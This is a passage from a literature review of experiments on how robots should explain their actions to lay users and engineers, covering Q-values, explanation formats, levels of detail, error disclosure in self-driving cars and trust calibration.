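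### Q-values and percentages

A robot trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions by their Q-values, so its most direct explanation of an action is a number that means nothing to most people. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested a number that is easier to understand, the probability that the action leads to success.

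Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small online tasks, saw pictures or videos of robots in four settings: a grid representing an island, a simulated walk through several rooms to a table, an arm sorting objects by colour, and the same walk by a real Nao, a small humanoid robot. In each setting, the robot answered one question of the form "why did you do that?" and one of the form "why didn't you do this instead?". The answers contained either Q-values or percentages, chosen at random. On the island, for example, the robot explained its move east with either a Q-value of −0.411 or a 65.6% probability of reaching the goal. Participants rated the usefulness of each answer from 0 to 10.

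The researchers excluded about a fifth of the 228 participants for finishing in under five minutes, which left 183. Participants rated their own expertise in machine learning from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the 84 who chose 0 to 2 with the 22 who chose 8 to 10, and left out the 77 in between.

| Mean usefulness | Low self-rated expertise (84) | High self-rated expertise (22) |
|---|---|---|
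| Q-values, all answers | 1.94 | 7.33 |
| "Why did you?" | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| "Why didn't you?" | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Percentages, all answers | 7.56 | 8.36 |
| "Why did you?" | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| "Why didn't you?" | 7.88 | 8.15 |

People with low self-ratings found Q-values nearly useless, while those with high self-ratings found them almost as useful as percentages. But both groups preferred percentages, so the result doesn't support giving technical people technical language for its own sake.

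The low-expertise group rated answers to "why didn't you?" higher than standalone answers, while the high-expertise group rated them lower. Cruz and colleagues call these answers counterfactual, but they are contrastive. The low-expertise group's preference is easy to understand, because a Q-value of 0.181 could be good or bad by itself but is clearly better than one of −0.998. The high-expertise group's preference is odd, because somebody who understands Q-values should know that one alone doesn't show whether the robot had a better option.

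The high-expertise group's preference for standalone answers may also be due to chance. It amounts to only 0.15 points with Q-values and 0.43 with percentages, and each average comes from only about 44 ratings. The paper's significance tests did not compare the two groups, or contrastive answers with standalone ones. They combined all 183 participants and showed that Q-values scored below 5, the midpoint of the scale, and percentages above it. The two groups' ratings of Q-values differ by 5.4 points, more than twice the standard deviation within either group, so that difference is probably real even without a test.

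Even the low-expertise group's preference for contrastive answers may depend on the situation, since the two questions in each setting were about different moves. Judging by the test statistics, participants as a whole seem to have preferred the standalone answer to the contrastive one when the arm was sorting objects.

### How faithful the percentage is

The method for turning Q-values into percentages comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), *Explainable robotic systems*. Suppose a robot receives a reward R only when it reaches its goal. Training multiplies future rewards by a discount factor γ for every step the robot has to wait, so an action that is n steps from the goal has a Q-value of about R × γⁿ. In the walk to the table, R is 1 and γ is 0.9, and a Q-value of 0.621 therefore means that the goal is about 4.5 steps away. The estimated probability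 of success is

P = ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. For the Q-value of 0.621:

1. Dividing by the total reward of 1 leaves 0.621.
2. The base-10 logarithm of 0.621 is −0.207.
3. Half of that is −0.103.
4. Adding 1 gives 0.897, or 89.7%.

This calculation doesn't count successes or failures. With γ at 0.9, every extra step to the goal lowers the result by 2.3 percentage points. A ten-step route that never fails would get 77%, and an equally safe 44-step route would get 0%. With γ at 0.99, the ten-step route would get 98%, although the robot would be no more likely to reach the goal. In practice, learned Q-values also fall when an action often ends in failure, so the percentage mixes the risk of failing with the distance to the goal.

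Cruz and colleagues chose the formula because its curve resembled the success rates they had counted. For each action in each room, they divided the number of times the robot had taken that action in a successful run by the total number of times it had taken it. Over the course of training, the formula's results typically differed from these rates by 8 to 10 percentage points. They could not make the same check for the sorting arm, which works from camera images and can encounter too many different situations to list.

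Some of the percentages that participants saw do not match the formula. In the Nao setting, a Q-value of 0.744 appeared as 95.8%, but the formula gives 93.6%. For the arm, whose total reward is 3, a Q-value of 0.237 appeared as 55.1%, but the formula gives 44.9%.

A higher Q-value still produces a higher percentage, except where both percentages reach 0 or 100%, so "I went left because left had the better chance" faithfully reports the comparison behind the robot's choice. The size of the percentage is less trustworthy. A lay user who hears "89.7%" will presumably expect about one failure in ten, and may use that estimate to decide whether to let the robot carry a full mug. The percentages could still meet Zhou and Danks's standard if they helped people predict the robot, but nobody tested whether they do. The Q-value and the discount factor would be more useful to an engineer, though neither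 would explain why the robot had learned to value one door over another.

### Reasons, actions and bare numbers

Q-values appear again in Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2022), *The Who in Explainable AI*, this time without any label. Participants imagined that they were explorers trapped on another planet, waiting for robots to bring food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Three robots made exactly the same moves, and participants saw each of them succeed once and fail once. Only the commentary differed:

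- One robot gave reasons, such as having to wait patiently for a gap between the boulders.
- One stated its actions, as in "I will stand still."
- One displayed five unlabelled Q-values, one for each possible action.

The technical participants were 96 undergraduates on an AI course who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning. The lay participants were 53 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups took a short knowledge test, on which the students averaged 4.73 out of 5 and the workers 0.91. These scores make the division between the groups much firmer than self-ratings alone would.

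Everyone ranked the three robots on five qualities, without ties. In the table, ">" marks a statistically significant preference and "=" marks the lack of one.

| Quality | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it can do its task | Reasons > actions = numbers | Reasons = actions > numbers |
| Friendliness | Reasons > actions > numbers | Reasons > actions > numbers |
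| Intelligence | Reasons > numbers > actions | Reasons = actions = numbers |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons > actions = numbers | Reasons = actions > numbers |
| Understandability | Reasons > actions > numbers | Reasons = actions > numbers |

The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons. But across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the number robot higher were about twice those of the lay group, and for understandability they were almost nine times as high. The lay group's odds of ranking the action robot higher were about twice the students'. Some of the lay group's "=" signs may simply reflect its smaller size.

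Ehsan and colleagues conclude from the participants' written comments that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more so. The students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, although all three robots were following the same one. One wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Many also expected the numbers to help them find faults or predict the robot's next move, though they admitted they could not yet make sense of them. A small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number.

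Lay participants were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote that the robot must be intelligent "because I could not understand" its output. Others associated numbers with precision. This is consistent with the low rating of 1.94 that Q-values received in the other experiment, because that rating was for usefulness, and people can find an answer useless and still think that the robot is clever.

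The comments also show why the action robot did better with lay participants, who used its statements to check that it was doing what it said and were reassured that nothing had gone wrong. The students dismissed the same statements as something any programmer could trigger with a line of code.

The robot that both groups liked best gave the least faithful explanations. Its reasons came from a language-translation network trained to produce what a person might say in the robot's place, but the robot actually chose its actions using Q-values, which participants liked least as explanations. Its explanations also included jokes, which participants enjoyed, so its lead cannot be attributed to the reasons alone. Participants could not declare a tie, so someone who found all three robots very hard to understand still had to name one as the most understandable.

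The students' faith in numbers is the more interesting result for engineers, but it may fade with experience. Some of the motion-planning experts in Brandão and colleagues' study were not satisfied with a comparison of path costs and asked for the reason behind it. The students never had to repair the robot, so they did not find out how little they could learn about the cause of a fault from five Q-values.

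### Liking an explanation and predicting with it

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether explanations helped 231 people from Mechanical Turk anticipate what a robot would do. Neither of the experiments above checked this. The robot was a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway, and the explanations covered its whole policy instead of a single action.

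The policy was a small decision tree, three tests deep. Each participant received it in one of four formats: as a tree diagram, as plain text generated from the tree, as simplified and better laid-out text, or as a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same information and described the car's real decision process, so any difference between them came from the presentation. The experiment had four steps:

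1. Participants watched the car for a minute, at the end of which it either crossed a finish line or crashed. The policy was the same in both videos.
2. They watched four short clips, predicted the car's next moves from five options, and stated how confident they were.
3. They did the prediction tasks again with the explanation in front of them.
4. They rated the explanation and the car for usefulness, ease of use, trust and similar qualities.

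The main score measures justified confidence by adding a participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, for each right answer and subtracting it for each wrong one. Someone who gets two of the four clips right without the explanation, with a confidence of 0.6 on all four, scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If she then gets all four right with the explanation, at a confidence of 0.8, her score rises to 3.2.

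Participants found the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, but predicted the car's moves better with the tree. In the statistical analysis, they got roughly one more answer out of four right with the tree than with either text. The program, which people found hardest to use, also improved the main score more than the simplified text did. So the format people rate highest may not be the one that most helps them understand, and a study that collects only ratings, like that of Cruz and colleagues, might recommend the wrong one.

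The more computer science experience participants reported, the worse the simplified text worked for prediction relative to the tree and the program, and the weaker their preference for text over programs. This is probably the best evidence from these experiments that technical background affects which explanation works, since it concerns predictions as well as opinions. But the result is relative, so it does not establish that people with little experience predicted better with text than with a tree. Only 46 participants reported any experience, or about a dozen for each format if they were evenly spread. Tambwekar and Gombolay measured experience with a four-point self-rating and suggest using a short competency quiz in future work.

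The comments suggest how a format can make an explanation less useful. One participant found the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first choice without reassuring them. But a participant who received the tree said it drew their attention to the other car that mattered most in the decision.

Seeing the car crash worsened people's attitude towards it but did not make them significantly worse at predicting its moves or significantly change their ratings of usefulness and ease of use. The effect on trust is uncertain, because the data did not meet the assumptions of the test that detected one. Since the policy was the same in both videos, the difference in attitude reflected which minute of driving people saw. A lay user who first sees a household robot when it is performing badly may dislike it just as much after a good explanation, even if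 the explanation helps them predict what the robot will do.

The tree's success may also depend on its size. A three-level diagram fits on a page, but the policy of a real self-driving car would not, and an end-to-end learned policy doesn't consist of tests like those in the tree.

### Traits other than expertise

People without technical training also differ among themselves. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, surveyed 468 people in the United Kingdom about a household robot. Each participant read about 28 of the robot's actions, such as preparing a meal, with one explanation per action, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. The explanations gave the robot's goal, the belief that had prompted the action (such as that it was close to a usual mealtime), both, or, as a baseline, only a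 restatement of the action.

Each kind of explanation covered seven actions, so total scores could range from 7 to 49. The median was 42 for explanations that combined goals and beliefs, 38 for beliefs alone, 36 for goals alone and 20 for the baseline. The combined explanation scored highest, or tied for highest, with 64% of participants.

The survey then asked about the participants themselves and their view of the robot:

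- People with a positive attitude towards the robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including the baseline that explained nothing.
- Those who considered the robot rational gave higher ratings to all the explanations that contained reasons.
- Those who considered it autonomous gave higher ratings to explanations that included a belief.
- People anxious about the robot saw less added value in reasons, once the researchers had subtracted each person's baseline rating.
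- People who tend to attribute events to the interplay of a person and their surroundings saw more value in the combined explanation, whereas those who attend to the whole scene more than its details saw less in it.
- Enjoyment of hard thinking made no significant difference.

These effects were small compared with the effect of content. A one-step increase on the scale for any trait was associated with a change of less than two points, while the combined explanation and the baseline differed by 22 points. The direction of some effects is also unclear. Participants judged how rational and autonomous the robot was after reading its explanations, so finding the explanations useful may have led them to see the robot as rational, rather than the reverse.

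The result for attitude matters most for comparing technical and lay audiences. If people who like a robot give high marks even to an empty explanation, a group's high ratings may express enthusiasm for the technology. The 22 people who rated their machine-learning expertise at 8 or more may have been such a group, which would help explain why they gave 7.41 to a lone Q-value. That experiment had no empty explanation, so its data can't show whether enthusiasm raised their ratings. Kopecka, Such and Luck avoided the problem by subtracting the baseline, after which attitude no longer had a significant effect.

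Expectations also depend on the robot's appearance. In Kopecka and Such (2025), *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, people each saw one of three household robots and wrote how they would expect it to explain its actions, which were the same for all three robots. Most people attributed mental capacities to the robot they saw, and this tendency was stronger the more human the robot looked. Two studies of similar people can therefore get different answers because their robots look different.

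### Who the experts were

Comparing technical and lay audiences is difficult throughout explainable AI research. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and most do not report enough about participants' expertise for others to compare the results. The survey recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the subject area, AI and data analysis, with evidence such as their role or years of experience.

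A self-rating provides little of that evidence. Someone who has finished an online course and an engineer who has trained robots for ten years may both choose 8 out of 10, or the engineer may choose 7 because they are more aware of what they don't know. Of the 183 people who rated Q-values and percentages, 33 reported professional experience in machine learning, but the researchers divided the groups by self-rating instead. Machine learning is also only one part of robotics, and a specialist in it may never have diagnosed a hardware fault such as a loose cable.

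Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, proposed giving the same explanation to engineers and lay riders of self-driving cars. The later study recruited students instead, on the grounds that many of them will go on to build AI systems and that training shapes how they see explanations. Students who have passed a test do have some knowledge, but it comes from coursework, so the study is good evidence of how an AI course affects people. One student wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things", which expresses an ambition more than experience of fixing them.

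Even with real engineers, preference scores would be a weak guide to which explanations help. The industrial programmers in Fares and Herbold's study felt that an AI agent helped them, but it did not help them fix more errors. To find out what helps engineers, an experiment would have to give them a faulty robot and record what they repair.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to give practising robot engineers and lay users the same explanation. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) includes AI experts, domain experts and non-experts, but its agricultural case had 15, 4 and 13 of them respectively, and an AI expert may know nothing about robots. Participants also guessed the intended audience of each explanation. In the agricultural case, they recognized 90% of the explanations meant for AI experts but only 23.3% of those meant for non-experts, so an explanation that its designers consider simple may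 not seem simple to readers.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) avoids self-ratings by controlling what people know. In its online game, one person writes a robot's request for help, and others read it and try to do what the robot needs, but cannot ask questions. "Experts" see extra information that "novices" do not, such as the names of rooms or robot parts. In one task, the robot needs someone to connect two parts with invented names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin". Only experts see these names beside the parts, and novices cannot discover them.

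Experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%, even though the writers knew what their readers might lack. In a separate test with requests written by language models, experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%. Both groups read the same requests, and the tests measured whether they succeeded, so the results show more strongly than ratings could that wording that works for one reader can fail another.

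In the repair task, novices did better with requests that gave a part's name and its shape or colour than with requests that gave the name alone, which suggests that a single message can sometimes serve both experts and novices. "Connect the Vornak, the blue cylinder" adds three words for the expert and gives the novice something to look for. But the game's experts and novices differ only in some on-screen labels, and nobody could learn from such labels how a safety margin can leave a motion planner without a path.

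## Experiments on how much detail an explanation should carry

The usual advice to give engineers more detail and lay users less, which *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) repeats, is hard to test because "detail" can mean at least three things. Length is how many facts an explanation contains, specificity is how exactly it describes each of them, and depth is how far back it goes in the chain of causes. The robot that failed to put a mug on the shelf could be brief or detailed in each sense:

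| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "I couldn't put the mug on the shelf." | "I drove to the shelf, raised my arm, stopped and lowered it again. I'm still holding the mug." |
| Specificity | "Something is in my way." | "A chair that sticks out 65 centimetres from the shelf is in my way." |
| Depth | "I couldn't reach the shelf." | "I couldn't reach the shelf because a chair kept me too far away, and it did so because my safety margin is too wide." |

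The long version in the first row contains no reason. "My safety margin is too wide" has only six words but identifies the setting an engineer needs to change. The verbalization space has scales for vocabulary and quantity but none for depth, which the motion-planning experts mostly asked for. Experiments seldom separate length, depth and specificity, partly because a deeper or more specific explanation usually takes more words.

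### What to leave out

One way to shorten an explanation is to skip the steps that hardly matter. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, did this for a robot that crosses a map of numbered squares. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The software calculates the expected distance to the destination after every possible move. The robot explains its choice only at critical squares, where the distances for the best and worst moves differ by more than a chosen threshold. From square 10, for example, the expected distance is 5.7 squares after a move east and 9.7 after a move south, a difference of 4. With a threshold of 0, the robot explains its choice there and skips squares where every move is equally good.

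Chen and colleagues showed 100 Mechanical Turk workers three larger maps, each with a route and several explanations of it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. They spent less time on explanations that covered only the critical squares, but understood and trusted them less than a list of every move. When they had to choose, 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% the selective explanation. Chen and colleagues suspect the full list's length made it seem better supported than the selective explanation, although it wasn't.

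Adding a reason worked better than removing steps. People rated both their understanding and their trust higher when the explanation was "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route" than when it left out the reason. A different reason, that the move left the robot the most flexible route, improved understanding but had little effect on trust. The understanding ratings measure how well people thought they understood, since nobody had to predict the robot's next move.

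The version that combined the critical squares with both reasons was less successful than the paper's abstract suggests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the detailed results that it did not increase understanding as they had expected, though it took people much less time than the full list. A list of every move is still readable on a map of 100 squares, but Chen and colleagues expect skipping some moves to become more useful as the number of possible situations grows.

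Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shortens explanations by keeping only the facts that answer the listener's question. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. Asked why it did this, it gives six facts, including that Ann, whose office has better coffee, is out. Asked the contrastive question of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two facts, that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten facts.

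Winikoff described decisions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to people recruited online, who received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. The analysis covers 104 people, 38 of whom had no programming experience. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, but 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Trust without any explanation was in between and did not differ significantly from either. In two of the six scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got the full one.

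But participants didn't always like the shorter version. In a direct comparison, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. One of the less popular contrastive explanations compared turning a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Winikoff suggests that few participants had tossing in mind, and the comparison left out the useful fact that the pancake was ready to turn.

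Which details an explanation leaves out therefore seems to matter more than how many. Chen and colleagues removed moves that people may have wanted in order to follow the route, while Winikoff removed facts irrelevant to the question. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study similarly gave their highest ratings to the one circumstance that explained the robot's action. But a robot can leave out the right details only if it knows which alternative the listener is considering.

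### Timing and time pressure

People who must act on a robot's words while it is moving may need a different amount of detail from people who read about it afterwards. *Levels of explanation* (Kumar, Keidar and Edan, 2024) tested this with a telepresence robot, a wheeled base with a screen and cameras that someone controls from another room. The robot visited three patients in a mock clinic. It drove itself until it met an obstacle, then stopped and told the user how to steer around it with the arrow keys. At each bedside, the user checked the patient's vital signs through the camera and chose a treatment.

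The researchers built three levels from two ingredients, the amount of information and its timing:

| Level | Instructions for getting around the obstacle | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| High | Eight single movements, such as "Turn left 90 degrees" | One at a time, as the user completes each |
| Medium | Four pairs of movements, such as "Turn left and move forward" | One pair at a time |
| Low | "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left" | All at once, before the user starts |

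The high level also included a reminder to check the patient's vital signs. Kumar and colleagues left out a fourth combination, detailed instructions given all at once, because they thought it would overload people.

Sixty students each used all three levels. Half had 70 seconds to get past each obstacle, and the other half had no time limit. All had programmed robots, but none had driven one remotely. Kumar and colleagues chose only people with a technical background because they expected those without one to need the high level, so the experiment could not test this expectation.

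The low level was worst on every measure, with or without a time limit. Students took longer, hit obstacles more often, made more wrong movements and asked the experimenter for help more often. They also trusted the robot less and found the interaction less fluent and the explanations less adequate.

The high and medium levels were much closer. With the time limit, they did not differ significantly on any measure. Without it, the high level led to fewer collisions, wrong movements and requests for help than the medium level, and students found its explanations more adequate, but completion time, fluency and trust did not differ significantly. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the shorter, medium instructions would work best under time pressure, but these instructions did about as well as the longer ones. The researchers analysed the timed and untimed groups separately and did not test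 whether the gap between the levels changed, so the results don't establish that the time limit removed the benefit of extra detail.

Preferences were also similar in the two groups. With the time limit, 13 of the 30 students preferred the high level of detail, 12 the medium and 2 the low. Without it, 16 preferred the high level, 9 the medium and 1 the low. The remaining students had no single favourite. Under time pressure, some students found exact instructions calming, while others said the instructions slowed them down.

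The low level probably failed more because of its timing than its length. Users had to remember four turns while steering, and the instruction left out the need to drive forward between turns. None of the levels included the reason the robot could not get around the obstacle by itself, so the experiment does not show how deep an explanation should go.

Too many messages can also be a problem. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot guide dog that leads a person along a hallway by a harness handle. A language model receives data from the robot and writes spoken messages, such as "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." Its instructions set a limit of eight words per message, so the researchers varied the information behind the messages and their frequency instead of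 their length. Twelve people tried three versions:

- The first gave the language model only the obstacles in view, and produced a message every three seconds.
- The second added the planned route, with the same interval.
- The third used the route and four camera frames instead of one, and produced a message every two seconds.

Mean satisfaction with the explanations was 3.30 out of 5 for the first version, 3.74 for the second and 3.26 for the third. Only the difference between the second and third versions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust in the robot was also higher with the second version (3.81) than with the third (3.49), but this difference was not quite significant after correction. The evidence that information about the route helps is therefore tentative.

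The third version changed both the amount of information and the frequency of messages, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these people disliked. It was probably the frequency, because sighted participants found the messages too frequent, and at eight words every two seconds the robot would have to speak 240 words a minute, faster than most people talk.

Only two of the twelve participants were blind or visually impaired. The other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. The paper does not report how much any of them knew about robotics. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not complain of overload, and they liked hearing about the same obstacle more than once. They also preferred words such as "near", while some sighted participants wanted exact distances. Two people are too few to establish what blind users need, but their comments suggest that sighted people in masks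 are a poor substitute.

Both also trusted the robot more because its messages sounded definite. One said "it wasn't guessing." But the second and third versions sometimes announced turns that did not exist.

### Specific explanations that reveal mistakes

A specific explanation makes it easier for people to notice when a robot is wrong. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied this in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) with 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The participants were students, university employees and members of a recruitment website, and only two had ever been in a self-driving car. Each person took three rides of about four minutes in a simulated self-driving car that announced what it saw and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

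On one ride, the explanations used vague terms, with "traffic sign" for every traffic light, "road user" for every pedestrian and "vehicle" for everything else that moved. On the other two rides, they used specific words such as "motorbike" and "red". One of these rides had a single error in 22 explanations, a car described as a van. The other had 12 errors in 24 explanations, such as a pedestrian described as a cyclist or a green light described as switched off. The researchers inserted errors only into the explanations, so the car always obeyed the rules and never hit anything.

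After each ride, passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7. During the ride, they could also press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Mean | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

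Omeiza and colleagues found that specificity had no significant effect on passengers' feelings of safety, but passengers felt less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors instead of few. The vague ride scored almost the same as the mostly correct specific ride. It scored about a point higher than the ride with many errors, but that difference was not significant. These results do not support the abstract's claim that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety, and the paper's introduction describes them more accurately.

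Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. They also wanted to take control significantly more on that ride than on the vague one, but no other difference in this wish was significant. The wish rose by about half a point from the vague ride to the mostly correct one, and by about the same amount again on the ride with many errors, so specificity itself may increase it.

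An earlier paper with a similar result almost certainly describes the same experiment, so the finding still needs a replication. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) report that passengers wanted to take control significantly more after the mostly correct specific ride than after the vague one. They suggest that passengers who understand the car's reasoning can compare it with how they would drive themselves. The paper has 39 participants with the same mix of men and women, and the same averages for both rides. It also gives average ranks of 2.15 and 2.22 for safety, which are impossible if each person rated only two rides.

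The passengers' comments show that vague explanations can also cause problems. Twenty-five of the 39 passengers found the explanations implausible on the ride with many errors, while six found the vague explanations unintelligible. One passenger began to doubt the car's actions because it mentioned only "traffic signs" and not the colour of the lights. Another, however, felt less anxious with words like "vehicle" because they were at least correct.

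### Whether to tell passengers about mistakes

The same explanation can help a developer and alarm a passenger. A developer who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist has found a fault in its perception software, and can look for similar cases in the logs or improve the training data. A passenger can't do either, and in the simulator the wrong labels never affected the driving, so learning about them only made the ride less pleasant.

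Hiding the mistakes carries a different risk, which is that passengers cannot adjust their trust to the software's accuracy. They get the same word, "vehicle", whether the software recognizes vans perfectly or confuses them with cars half the time. In real traffic, the labels can matter a great deal. A cyclist may cross the car's path much faster than a pedestrian would, so a car that mistakes the cyclist for a pedestrian could brake too late. A passenger who is anxious about a 50% error rate may then judge the car more accurately than one who feels safe.

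The experiment cannot show which passengers had better calibrated trust. Their anxiety was unnecessary on these rides, because the car drove correctly throughout, but the errors would be a good reason to hesitate before taking the same car through a busy city. The researchers also did not test what happens if passengers who have heard only vague explanations later find out about the errors.

Omeiza and colleagues recommend that cars also communicate their confidence and limitations. A car could keep the exact labels in a log for developers and tell passengers only what it has identified with high confidence. If it can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, "someone is crossing" is true either way. But the experiment's vague vocabulary counted cyclists as vehicles, so a car that mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist would have said "vehicle", and passengers would have heard the error.

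### Naming what the robot is unsure about

Admitting a weakness is more useful when the listener can do something about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot arm that people guide by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The robot has to infer how much they care about keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop and from people.

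Suppose someone guides the arm across the table three times. The mug is upright every time, but it passes the laptop at distances of 10, 35 and 60 centimetres. This person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy watching the mug to think about it. The robot's model of demonstrations includes both possibilities:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here P(τ) is the probability that the person demonstrates the path τ, and φᵢ(τ) measures one feature of that path, such as its distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much the feature matters to the person, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, so the software can't learn θᵢ from the demonstrations. The software therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then names the feature, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle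 distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They rated their experience of operating robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so they were not typical lay users, though not necessarily engineers either. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would currently do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which the researchers had chosen in advance so that the message was always correct.

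Naming the feature slightly improved what the robot learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the paths it then chose rose by 0.021. Path quality fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked, and by 0.016 when it showed its planned movement first.

Even this gain depended on how the software used the new demonstrations. After the robot named the laptop, the software assumed that people were concentrating on it and gave their demonstrations more weight for that feature and less for the others. Without this weighting, quality fell by 0.017 in this condition too. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by justifying the software's assumption about what people were paying attention to.

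Most people who received the message reported focusing on the feature the robot had named, whereas those who watched its planned movement often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But the message was not specific enough. Some people thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance from the laptop and moved closer to it than before, while others kept as far away as they could. A short request like "Show me how close to the laptop is too close" might have avoided the confusion.

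Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the planned movement, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked seeing the movement found it easier to correct an existing path than to plan a new demonstration.

### Time, task and error rate

These experiments do not support a single best amount of detail. Someone steering a robot around an obstacle needs every step, but not all at once. Someone puzzled by one decision needs the fact that explains it, and someone correcting a robot needs to know exactly what to show it. Time pressure had less effect than Kumar and colleagues expected, though their students could take the instructions one at a time. By contrast, the guide dog's messages came at fixed intervals, whether or not the listener was ready.

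None of the experiments compared engineers with lay users, so they don't show whether engineers want more detail. The findings on passengers' reactions to errors and on skipping steps in a route come only from lay participants, as far as their backgrounds are known, and the telepresence findings come only from technical participants. Depth received the least attention. Chen and colleagues went back only one step, from a move to the reason for it, and nobody tested deeper causes.

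Passengers felt about as safe with specific explanations as with vague ones, but they felt less safe with specific ones when half of those were wrong. A manufacturer that wanted calm passengers would therefore have the most reason to use vague explanations in its least reliable cars, where passengers most need to know about errors.

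## Experiments on whether explanations calibrate trust

Most experiments ask people how much they trust a robot that explains itself. A passenger who feels calm in an unreliable car would count as a success by that measure, even though she trusts the car too much. Some experiments record whether people follow the robot's advice or leave it unwatched, but few can show whether people rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

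### More trust and better-calibrated trust

Suppose a warehouse robot scans boxes and tells workers whether to handle each one as fragile or ordinary. It is right 70% of the time. There are only two options, so a worker who rejects wrong advice makes the right choice. Three groups of workers hear different explanations with the advice:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct choices |
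|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 80% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Group B | 85% | 30% | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Group C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |

Group A chooses correctly when it follows right advice (70% × 95% = 66.5% of boxes) and when it rejects wrong advice (30% × 20% = 6%), for a total of 72.5%. For group B, the total is 59.5% + 21% = 80.5%. Group A follows the robot more and would probably give it a higher trust rating, but it does little better than the 70% that workers would get by always obeying. Group B's trust is better calibrated because its workers can often tell good advice from bad.

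Group C follows the robot exactly as often as the robot is right, but it makes the most mistakes because it follows good and bad advice equally often. An overall compliance rate that matches the robot's reliability therefore doesn't prove that trust is calibrated.

Researchers can test calibration by counting how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, as Silva and colleagues do when they measure inappropriate compliance. They can also vary the robot's reliability and check whether trust changes with it. A trust rating for a single robot of fixed ability does not test calibration.

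In the position paper *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance. They report no experiment, but they want researchers to combine self-reports with behavioural measures, such as how often people intervene. By their definition, an explanation that raises trust ratings makes a robot more trustworthy only if it also helps people rely on the robot at the right times.

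### Explanations that raise trust ratings

People can report more trust simply because they like an explanation. In Young and colleagues' guide-dog study, trust tended to be higher with the version whose explanations people found more satisfying.

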